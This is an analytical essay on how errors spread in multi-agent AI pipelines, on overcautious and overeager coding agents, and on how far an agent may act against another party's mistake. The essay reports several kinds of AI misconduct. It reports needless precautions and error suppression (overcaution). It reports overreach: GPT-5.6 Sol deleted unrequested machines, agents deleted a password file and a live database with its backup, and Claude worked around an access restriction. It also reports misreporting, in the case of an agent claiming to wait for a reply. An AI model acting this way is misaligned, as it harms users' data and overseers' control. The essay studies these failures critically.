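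### How a wrong figure becomes a confident sentence

For *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar built a pipeline of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher copies figures from a company's official filings, and an analyst calculates ratios and yearly changes from them. A writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is internally consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output on 140 questions, moving most amounts up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

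In one example, the researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, when they actually fell by about 4%. The writer blames supply chain problems for the rise, and the reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar describe four states that an error passes through: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. Anyone with the filing can check a raw fact by comparing two numbers. To check a derived figure, they have to work out which numbers went into it and redo the calculation. A narrative phrase such as "significant cost headwinds" may contain no number to check. The error becomes invisible once the reviewer has approved the report, because readers then have no reason to doubt the report.

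To measure this, Singh and Pawar checked each stage for the planted errors in two ways. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and they ran a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
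| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final report, both methods missed the same 23.7% of the errors, but some of those errors may no longer have been there. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures were still present at the end. A short report leaves out many numbers, and no detector can find a number that the writer dropped. The table therefore probably exaggerates how hard errors are to detect, though a false conclusion can remain after the figure behind it is gone.

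### Checks at each handoff

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles. One had no checks. Another ran the number-matching program once, after the reviewer. The third ran it after each of the first three agents and passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
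| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that when to check matters more than whether to check. But the experiment is better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a check has to come while somebody can still act on it. The check at the end could not have helped, because no later agent could correct the report and the check could not stop the report from going out. In other settings a last-step check can help. For example, a publishing agent that finds a bad price file at the last step can decline to publish it.

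The first check caught 75.4% of the errors by itself, and all three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three checks' miss rates (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) to predict that 10.6% of errors will get past all three. That calculation assumes the checks miss errors independently, but the later checks missed most of the errors that the first one missed, so 23.1% got through. These checks are ordinary code, and Kohli's panel of language models had the same weakness.

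The 89.3% miss rate for the last check is also misleading. It is a share of all 346 errors, but after the earlier corrections only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text. The last check caught 10.7% of the original errors, which is over 40% of those remaining. Turning a number into prose makes it harder to check, but by less than the published rates suggest.

Only one of 266 interventions was a false alarm, and the checks added about 0.9 seconds in total. But in 87 of the interventions, the program removed a false figure and the next agent failed to put in the correct one. The resulting gaps lowered the quality score, which is higher for consistent reports whether or not they are true.

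These results depend on the program having the correct figures. A price pipeline could match these results only with a trusted list of correct prices, and a shop with that list would have little need for the pricing team's file.

### Whether agents object without being told to

In the version without checks, nobody told the analyst to doubt the researcher. The false figure was in 96.8% of the researcher's outputs and 92.2% of the analyst's, so the analyst passed on about 95% of the errors it received. But when Singh and Pawar told the same model to look for suspicious figures in the researcher's output, it flagged 72.5% of the planted errors. The model could apparently recognise most of the errors as implausible but seldom acted on this while working as an analyst.

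The comparison isn't perfect. An analyst might repeat a figure but add that it looks odd, and the count would not reflect that doubt. Singh and Pawar also don't report how many correct figures the model flagged when they told it to be suspicious, so the instruction could have produced many false alarms. Among the other models they tested in this way, Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5 caught 87.0%. A cost that is 13% too high can look normal, and all of the models caught a smaller share of false dollar amounts than of false percentages. Qwen3.5 caught 85.6% of the false amounts and 98.0% of the false percentages, and the gap was wider for the other models.

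Agents also overlook evidence in runs where nobody has planted anything. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude read the full records of 95 runs in which a team of agents failed. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the mistake.

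In an extreme example from one log, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore such evidence. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and fixed the mistake, the run would probably have succeeded, and Wang and colleagues would not have studied it. But an agent that has read a contradiction has reason to suspect an error, so even the reliance rule would require it to stop and check.

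### Agents that redo the work

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied naturally occurring errors in chains of three agents that answered 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a critic could revise the result. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations.

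Barrak reports that executors and critics repaired errors at rates between 1.27% and 10.01% and made correct answers wrong at rates between 0.25% and 1.90%, but does not say what these are percentages of. Each rate works out to a whole number of cases if it is a share of every question from AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions, including those with nothing to repair. If so, the planners' average error rates roughly show how each executor handled the mistakes it received.

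| Executor | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 161 | 79 | 2 |
| Gemini | about 74 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | about 142 | 12 | 7 |

Claude therefore repaired about half of the errors that reached it, Gemini about one in seven, and GPT-4o about one in 12. These rates don't show that Claude is the best checker, because in one combination it followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, whose mistakes were probably easier to fix. Gemini never followed GPT-4o.

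All three executors corrected more answers than they made wrong, but they did so by solving the whole question again, which is expensive. Barrak estimates that the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model. A chain of three Geminis got 93.5% of the exam questions right, compared with 92.4% for one Gemini.

Barrak credits structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed format, with improvements of up to 36 percentage points. The largest was on programming questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three Claude agents rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But the first agent, the planner, was already giving about 96% correct answers before any other agent saw them, while Claude working alone scored 54%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from a change in how the first agent worked.

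Reading another agent's reasoning can also lead an agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two small models answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and answered again. On cybersecurity, Microsoft's Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On computer networking, Google's Gemma 2 corrected five wrong answers and changed six right answers to wrong ones. Gemma 2 was the more accurate model in every subject, so it had less to gain from reading Phi-3's reasoning. Although the title refers to runtime monitoring, the paper reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or cost for a monitor.

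Some of Phi-3's improvement may have come from simply trying again. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a way to test this by comparing an agent's revision after it receives a message with its revision after it receives none.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

Two widely repeated figures suggest that errors multiply 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. Both come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six sets of tasks.

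The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the agents' logs. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centrally coordinated teams failed 53.7% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) still cites both figures in a discussion that defines error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities.

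Independent teams also differ from pipelines because their members work in parallel and a final step joins their answers without comparing them, so no agent receives another's mistake. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance.

Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in the teams whose members could check one another's work, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where agents can compare numbers directly. But those teams completed about as many tasks as single agents, and the centrally coordinated ones took nearly four times as many turns.

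### A separate monitor

Another option is an agent that only monitors the others. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a team's work after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. The monitor should raise the alarm at the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. It picked the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, picked the right step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of sound ones.

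The difference in false alarms would matter far more to the shop than the difference in detection. Suppose both monitors performed as well on price files as they did in testing, one file in 200 was bad, and each needless hold cost $50. The trained monitor would prevent about $14.90 of expected loss per file and cost $1.20 in false alarms. DeepSeek would prevent $13.50 and cost $21.50, so the shop would lose money even if the model were free to run. DeepSeek would be worth using only if more than about one file in 126 were bad.

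In practice the trained monitor would probably raise more false alarms than this, because Zhang and colleagues counted a run as sound only if it had no invalid tool calls and no step that strayed from its goal, and real agents often succeed despite such slips. The monitor did almost as well on an outside collection of failures, picking the right step 57.7% of the time, but that collection has no successful runs on which to measure false alarms. The paper's main results measure whether the alarms were correct, not whether stopping at that point led to a better outcome. The monitor has to run after every step, so a long task needs many checks, though each uses only a small model.

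Ordinary code can do some of the checking. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects an agent's typed commands before the computer runs them. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly stopped 10.0% of the valid ones. The parts that check a command's grammar and whether the named program exists caught half of all the errors, and every false alarm came from the part that checks the command's options. An owner could have the options check only issue warnings and let the other parts block commands.

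A false alarm can also do more damage than a delay. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent whose work is correct is falsely told that it caused a failure. Some agents accept the accusation and break the correct work. If a pricing agent responded to a mistaken hold by changing a correct file, the loss could be much more than $50.

### Planted errors and natural ones

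*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Planting an error also makes its effect easier to measure. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes giving a tool one valid-looking but wrong input and comparing the result with a clean run of the same task.

But a planted error is usually a single wrong value in a place the researcher chose. Singh and Pawar changed dollar amounts by at least 15%, and they expect their checks would catch fewer errors of under 5%. The natural errors that Wang and colleagues traced were mostly poor decisions and invented facts, and comparing figures against a correct list would not reveal a poor decision. In a more unusual failure, a content filter shut down one team's coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs, and the surrounding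 software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Studies of both kinds can make agents look worse at catching mistakes than they are. Zhang and colleagues discarded planted errors that later agents had repaired, and Wang and colleagues looked only at failures. Barrak avoided this problem by counting every question, but multiple-choice questions are much simpler than most of the work agents do.

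Experiments with planted errors also can't measure how often real errors occur. An owner could learn from such an experiment that a check catches 80% of bad files, but would still need the pipeline's own records to know whether one file in 200 is bad or one in 20,000.

### Which agent should check

These experiments can't settle whether the working agent or a separate monitor should do the checking, because none of them compared the two with the same information and budget. But they suggest that access to evidence matters a great deal. Singh and Pawar's analyst never saw the filings, so even if it had been suspicious, it could only have guessed which numbers were wrong.

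Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested what happens when an agent gets better evidence. They planted errors in six kinds of team and used measurements of how each agent responded to bad input to predict how far errors would spread. They then gave relevant source documents to the agent whose work had deteriorated most, after allowing for the errors it had inherited. Accuracy was on average 19 points higher than in teams with no documents, and the teams processed 16% more text. The result suggests that a working agent with something to check against can do much better even without a separate monitor, though giving the documents to a different agent might have helped too.

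The publishing agent might therefore gain more from access to suppliers' invoices than from an instruction to be suspicious. Where a program can compare the prices with the invoices, it should do so, because it uses fewer resources than an agent and checks every file the same way. The case for the working agent to act is stronger when it finds contradictions during its own work, because it has already read them and no extra check is needed.

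## Coding agents that check too much or change too much

Coding agents read, write and run programs for software developers. Much of the code they work with belongs to other people, so they often have to deal with those people's mistakes. Another part of the program may call the agent's new function without a value it needs. A colleague may have forgotten to run a migration, which is a script that updates a database's structure to match new code. A deployment script, which releases a new version of a program, may point at the live database instead of the test copy.

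The last two mistakes take very little effort to guard against. The agent can read the database's version number before it runs the new code and compare the database's name with the request before it changes anything.

The missing value takes more judgment. Suppose the shop asks an agent for a function that calculates a delivery charge from a parcel's weight. To respond proportionately, the agent first checks where the program calls the function. If every caller always supplies a weight, the agent adds no check. Under design by contract, supplying the weight would also be the caller's job. If one caller takes the weight from a web form field that customers can leave blank, the agent makes the function stop with a clear error message when the weight is missing and adds a test for that case.

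An agent would be doing too much if it treated a missing weight as zero, made the program ignore any error in the calculation, repeated both steps in every function that handles parcels, and asked the developer to approve each change. Treating the weight as zero would do the most damage, because the shop would charge its lowest rate for a heavy parcel and nobody would see an error.

### Precautions that nobody needed

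In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs of coding tasks in which a single fact determines whether a precaution makes sense. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old Python expression with a newer command in two places. The project supports only versions of Python that have the command, so a fallback for older versions is pointless. The other version of the task includes a note that a separate tool copies the file and still runs on Python 3.8, so the same fallback guards against a foreseeable failure.

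Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted every task three times. When the facts made the precaution unnecessary, they took it anyway in 24% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5 and depended heavily on why the precaution was unnecessary.

| Fact that made the precaution unnecessary | Runs with the precaution when the fact was absent | When the fact was present |
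|---|---|---|
| The failure could not happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Somebody else was already responsible | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user had limited the amount of checking | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user had accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Agents responded strongly to a limit or a decision from the user. They hardly responded when somebody else was already responsible for the work, for example when an automatic service tested every change on three operating systems and six versions of Python. They did such work themselves in about a fifth of runs whether or not somebody else was already doing it, and the small difference between the two cases could easily be chance.

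That is evidence against expecting an agent to drop its own checks once the platform has one. But the facts in the last two rows were in the user's instructions, while those in the first two were mostly in the project's files, where an agent could miss them. So the owner of a price pipeline might do better to tell the publishing agent that the website rejects bad files than to leave the agent to find out.

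These needless precautions rarely broke anything, and 92.7% of the runs that contained one still passed the task's tests. But they made more work for whoever had to use the code. When 20 experienced developers rated 800 successful runs, they said they would accept 78% of the runs without a needless precaution unchanged, compared with only 38% of the runs with one. If those rates held generally, about one run in ten (24% of the 40-point gap) would need rework only because of overcaution. The developers may have been harsher than a busy reviewer would be, though, because they could see the fact that made each precaution pointless.

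Luo and colleagues count an action as overcautious only if it guards against some failure, which separates overcaution from other extra work. They do not distinguish precautions against other people's mistakes from precautions against the agent's own. An agent that reruns its tests five times, for example, is mostly checking its own change.

### Extra code and hidden faults

A coding agent's patch (the set of changes it makes) is often much longer than a human developer's. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On a standard set of Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the problem. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%).

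A test is a precaution, partly against mistakes by whoever changes the code next. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the code to check whether the agents' tests were useful. Those tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files, so it would be a mistake to count every extra line as overcaution.

They also removed each block of code in turn and reran the task's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for human developers on the same tasks. When they added checks on how the program behaved, the agents' share was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'. So it is unclear whether agents write more needless code than people do. But 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising an error or suppressing one. The rest were harmless guards and duplicate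 checks.

Suppressing errors is the more worrying habit. Goedecke, a developer, describes asking an agent to group a wiki's pages by topic using a particular statistical method. Agents given such a task usually add a fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically if the method fails. The developer may then not know whether the method works. A publishing agent would hide an error in the same way if it couldn't read a price file and quietly published last night's prices instead. That might be sensible for one night, but only if the agent also told the pricing team.

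Extra checks do not necessarily solve this problem. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks. The system still had 22 incidents in eight weeks, and at least 28 times a failure produced no signal that a person could act on.

Agents also raise false alarms when they review their own patches. Goel and colleagues told models to justify each block of code and remove any they couldn't justify. About a third of the blocks the models removed were needed, and they found only 36% of the unneeded ones. The deletions turned 1.8% of the patches from working to broken.

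### Unnecessary questions

Asking the user is often the safest precaution, since it changes nothing. But it takes the user's time, and agents are poor at choosing what to ask. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones. When simply told to ask when necessary, the models asked only about 19% of the questions they should have, and only about 42% of the questions they did ask concerned something they needed to know. Another method, which triggers a question whenever several draft programs behave differently, raised the share of needed questions that were asked to 28%, but lowered the share of asked questions that were needed to 17%.

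Fang and colleagues did better by generating many possible questions, writing programs for two plausible answers to each, and keeping the questions whose programs behaved differently. With GPT-5.5, this raised the share of necessary questions asked from 15% to 37%, but the share of programs that worked rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Perhaps the agent had usually guessed right without asking, or failed to use the answers well.

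They also made a tool that reports unresolved choices after the agent has finished. In one demonstration, the agent coded a small change in 40 seconds for $0.47, and the report and a background test took another 105 seconds and cost $0.23. Running the tool would be well worth it before a risky release but annoying after every edit.

Agents can learn to ask fewer questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to prefer questions that affect the result and that users can answer. It helped solve as many underspecified tasks as GPT-5 did, with 41% fewer questions. The timing of questions also matters. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), two models did worse when they could keep asking questions while coding than when they had to ask them all first. One model solved 30 of 100 tasks only under the ask-first rule and seven only under the other rule. For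 the second model, the figures were 29 and three.

### Errors that agents fix by themselves

A precaution can also be unnecessary because the other party is about to correct the mistake. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, looked for such cases in 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites. In one, an agent booking a flight typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake on the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

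Agents recovered without help from 725 of the 1,403 errors found. The recovery rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on Web tasks. Recovery usually took two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks, though one recovery took 78.

A second agent that stepped in at every error would therefore have acted needlessly about half the time, even if it never mistook correct work for an error. If it had waited two steps on desktop tasks, the first agent would have fixed roughly a quarter of all errors on its own, because about half of the recoveries took two steps or fewer. But help with the 45% of errors that agents never fixed would have come two steps later.

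Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model, their method flagged between 59% and 75% of the errors that went unfixed, and about 70% to 72% of the errors it flagged did go unfixed. About three in ten interventions based on its flags would therefore be unnecessary.

Nobody stepped in, so the study shows how often help was unnecessary but not how often it would have worked. These agents also got quick feedback, since a browser shows at once that text is in the wrong place. Faults in code can stay hidden much longer. *FeatureArc* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents add features in stages to their own earlier work. After a failed stage, the agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents' own tests were little help. Agents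 finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages.

Waiting makes sense when the other agent will soon see its mistake and can still undo it, as with a wrong character in a search box. It doesn't make sense when a price is wrong by a factor of 100 and customers have started buying, because the agent won't see the mistake soon and can't undo it.

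### Doing more than the user asked

Overreach and overcaution are different failures, but both produce work the user did not want. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that family of models, describes a simulation based on real coding sessions inside the company. In the simulation, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took more actions than its predecessor that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI says such actions remained rare.

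In one real case, a user told Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later admitted that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI does not say whether the user gave the wrong names or Sol looked in the wrong place. The missing names showed that something was wrong, and asking the user one question would have dealt with either mistake.

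OpenAI says such behavior comes mainly from eagerness to finish the task and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Sol was not trying to protect anyone from a mistake, so telling it to anticipate fewer errors would not have saved the three machines.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured out-of-scope actions by coding agents given ordinary requests. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains some obvious rubbish and a file called ".env.old", which looks disposable but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding tools tested deleted the file. The user's mistake of keeping the only copy there was foreseeable, and an agent could have guarded against it by deleting only the obvious rubbish and asking about the rest.

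Across 500 scenarios, three tools that usually act without asking went out of scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the tool and model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before it continues and went out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

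The drawback of OpenHands is that it asks more needless questions. In Fang and colleagues' experiment on questions, it asked at least one on 32.5% of the 80 tasks with no missing details, compared with 5% for Claude Code. That experiment and the one on out-of-scope actions used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests about one needless question for each out-of-scope action avoided. Most people would accept a needless question to avoid an action that might delete their passwords, but they might not to avoid one that only tidied a comment. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let agents make more decisions without asking because it saves time.

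Stating the limits of a task can help even when the agent asks no questions. In 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that stating them cut Claude Code's rate of overstepping from between 16% and 21%, depending on the model, to below 4%. In a more varied set of scenarios, the difference for one of those models was only 2.6 percentage points.

Serious overreach seems less common in everyday work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue real coding sessions and scored how far they strayed, from 1 (least) to 10. The models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat these questions as instructions to change something.

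None of these measurements of overreach separates changes meant to prevent someone's error from changes made for other reasons. Qu and colleagues sort actions by type, such as excessive clean-up or altered settings. Goel and colleagues know when an agent wrote each unneeded block but not why, and a block that suppresses an error could be a guard against a careless caller or just bad code. In the examples with a visible motive, including the virtual machines and Kimi K3's answers, agents were mostly trying to be useful or finish a job. So the rates are poor evidence that anticipating other people's mistakes leads agents to overreach.

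### A deleted database and its backup

Agents that take needless precautions can still miss real dangers. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks from 35 software projects. The models solved 60.7% of the tasks as described, but dealt with related defects the description didn't mention only 14.8% of the time. The test does not penalise needless guards, so an agent that guarded against everything might do well on it and badly on *ParanoiaEval*.

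The damage from one missed precaution can be far greater than the annoyance of many extra ones. In 2026, a Claude-based agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. Qu and colleagues cite accounts that the deletion took nine seconds and required no human confirmation. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent deleted that too.

The agent erased the database by mistake, but another party had kept the backup beside the original, which was also a mistake. Before running a destructive command, the agent could have allowed for this by asking whether a copy existed elsewhere or by making one on separate storage. A separate copy would have limited the loss even if the agent had then run the wrong command.

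Nine seconds was too short for anyone to wait and see whether the agent would correct itself. Luo and colleagues count a backup as needless when a program can regenerate the files from material that is already safe. Nobody can regenerate a live database that way, so the agent should have checked for a separate copy even if nothing looked wrong.

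## How far an agent may go to prevent another's mistake

PocketOS would probably not have objected if the agent that deleted its database had first looked for a separate backup. Moving all of PocketOS's backups to another provider's servers would have guarded against the same mistake, but the company might well have objected if the agent had done so without asking, because where to keep the backups is the company's decision.

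### Responses from the least intrusive to the most

Suppose tonight's price file lists a $30 kettle at $3,000, and everything else looks a hundred times too expensive as well. The publishing agent could do any of the following.

| Response | In the price-file example | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check its own input | Compare the file with last night's | Access to both files |
| Delay its own action | Hold the file for an hour | Some freedom over when to publish |
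| Make its own action reversible | Keep last night's file ready to restore, or publish to one shop first | Permission to restore old prices, or to choose which shop goes first |
| Warn the other party | Tell the pricing team that the prices look wrong | Permission to contact the team |
| Ask a principal | Ask the head of the publishing team whether to go ahead | None, but somebody has to be there to answer |
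| Correct the other party's work | Divide every price by 100 | Consent from the pricing team, or from someone in charge of both teams |
| Block the other party | Shut the pricing agent out of the shared folder | Control over the pricing agent, which usually belongs to the pipeline's owner |

A check, a delay or a backup changes only how the agent does its own job. Refusing to publish tonight's file counts as a delay, because the agent withholds only its own action. A warning or a question informs someone but leaves the decision to them. Correcting the file takes a decision away from the pricing team, and permission to publish does not cover that. Locking the pricing agent out of the folder goes much further, since it may also stop good files from reaching other teams.

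The order is only a rough guide. Holding all the prices on the morning of a sale could disrupt the shop more than fixing one misspelt product name. Even a check can go too far if the agent has no right to the information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Claude may not have been trying to catch anyone's error, and Anthropic says the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact. But an agent that bypassed a supplier's paywall to check the price of a kettle would also be overreaching.

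More intrusive responses also need stronger evidence. Suppose that holding the file costs $50 whether it is good or bad, and that publishing badly wrong prices costs $5,000. If the agent wrongly divides every price by 100, perhaps because the prices are in another currency, it creates and publishes a bad file itself. Correcting the file is therefore cheaper than holding it only if the correction has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. When the nightly check raises an alarm, there is only about a 17% chance that the file is bad at all, which is easily enough to justify holding it but far too low to justify changing the prices.

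### How ships decide when to act

Sailors have a detailed rule for dealing with another party's mistake. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, when two engine-powered ships are on crossing courses and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the "give-way" vessel and must keep out of the way of the other, the "stand-on" vessel. The UK Supreme Court has called these crossing rules "of cardinal importance to the safety of navigation". Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action to keep well clear.

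Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed at first (North of England P&I Association, *Rule 17*, 2016). According to *Stand-on vessel*, a guide from the boating magazine PBO, this makes the ship easy to avoid, whereas the two ships could collide if both changed course. Cult of Sea's *Rule 17* adds that the crew must keep monitoring the situation. Sailors used to call the stand-on vessel "privileged", which was misleading because holding a steady course is also a duty.

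The stand-on vessel may act "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, but it may also wait. Regulations before 1972 did not allow acting this early, so a crew that could see the other ship failing to turn had to keep its course and speed until the situation was desperate.

Finally, the ships may get so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. The stand-on vessel must then take whatever action will best help to avoid one, regardless of why the ships got so close. At every stage, the give-way vessel must still keep out of the way.

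Acting early can be dangerous, as an example with two ships shows. Each is travelling at 10 knots and is one nautical mile from the point where their courses cross, so they will collide there in six minutes. One is heading north. The other is heading east and approaching from the first ship's left, so the eastbound ship has to give way. The ships will pass a mile apart if only the eastbound ship turns right and heads south, or if only the northbound ship turns left and heads west. But if both turn now, they will still collide in six minutes, a mile south and a mile west of the original crossing point.

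The American version of the rule, given in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel*, includes a provision against this. A stand-on vessel with an engine that acts early in a crossing situation must not turn left for a ship on its own left if it can avoid it. In the example, if the northbound ship turned right, the two would stay at least 1.4 miles apart whether the other ship also turned right or carried straight on.

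Two agents' corrections can conflict in a similar way. Suppose the pricing team notices that its file is in cents and tells the website to divide every price by 100. If the publishing agent has also divided them by 100, the shop will sell $30 kettles for 30 cents. Holding the file would have been safe whether or not the pricing team fixed the problem itself. An agent that cannot tell what the other party is about to do should prefer a response that works either way.

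### What the rule would mean for an agent

The publishing agent could follow similar stages. Say the file arrives at midnight and the shop publishes at 6 a.m. If the file looks normal, the agent publishes on time, as other teams expect. If the kettle is listed at $3,000, the agent warns the pricing team and gives it time to send a new file. If the team hasn't replied by 5 a.m., it is evidently not dealing with the problem, and the agent may hold the file. If no new file has arrived by 5:50, the team can no longer produce one in time, and the agent must hold the original.

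The pricing team keeps control for as long as it can still fix the file, and the agent does not need to be certain of an error before it acts. The warning at midnight also has a parallel at sea. Under another of the regulations, a ship that doubts whether the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision must immediately sound at least five short, rapid blasts on its whistle, even while changing its own course is still optional.

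Rule 17 also limits the stand-on vessel to action "by her manoeuvre alone", so the crew can turn or slow their own ship but gain no right to steer the other one. By analogy, an agent that has waited all night for a reply may hold the file, but the wait does not entitle it to rewrite the prices.

The comparison works less well for errors that nobody can see. A stand-on vessel does not slow down merely because one give-way vessel in 200 fails to turn, and if a file contained plausible wholesale prices, the failure would never become apparent. Rule 17 therefore gives the agent no reason to hold a normal-looking file. But the crew must keep a lookout even when everything seems fine, and running the nightly check is closer to that than publishing files unopened.

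Drivers and ships' crews know in advance who should give way. But if nobody has said which agent in a pipeline should fix a bad file, two agents may each wait for the other, or both may correct it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company added rules for agents in September 2025, comparing an agent to a consultant who works under an agreed scope of work. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the scope covers which parts of a task the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop for approval. "No exceptions apply" to the rule that the model must keep to the scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would give much better results, the model should tell the user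 and ask for one.

That would rule out dividing the prices by 100 if the agent's scope were only to publish the file. It may even rule out some warnings. In an example from OpenAI, a user is having difficulty with a colleague, and the model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must never message that person on its own initiative. A publishing agent can always tell its own principals that the prices look wrong, but it should ask before messaging the pricing team unless its scope includes such messages. A company that wants its agents to warn one another should say so when it sets them up.

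OpenAI also deals with mistakes in the instructions themselves, such as a missing "not" or contradictory details. The model should usually ask for confirmation before acting on such instructions if the action could do damage. This guidance covers people with authority to instruct the model, which might not include a pricing team. But OpenAI's rules on side effects apply when the agent itself publishes something, whoever made the mistake. The model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and before an irreversible step it can back up the current state or do a trial run. For instance, when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

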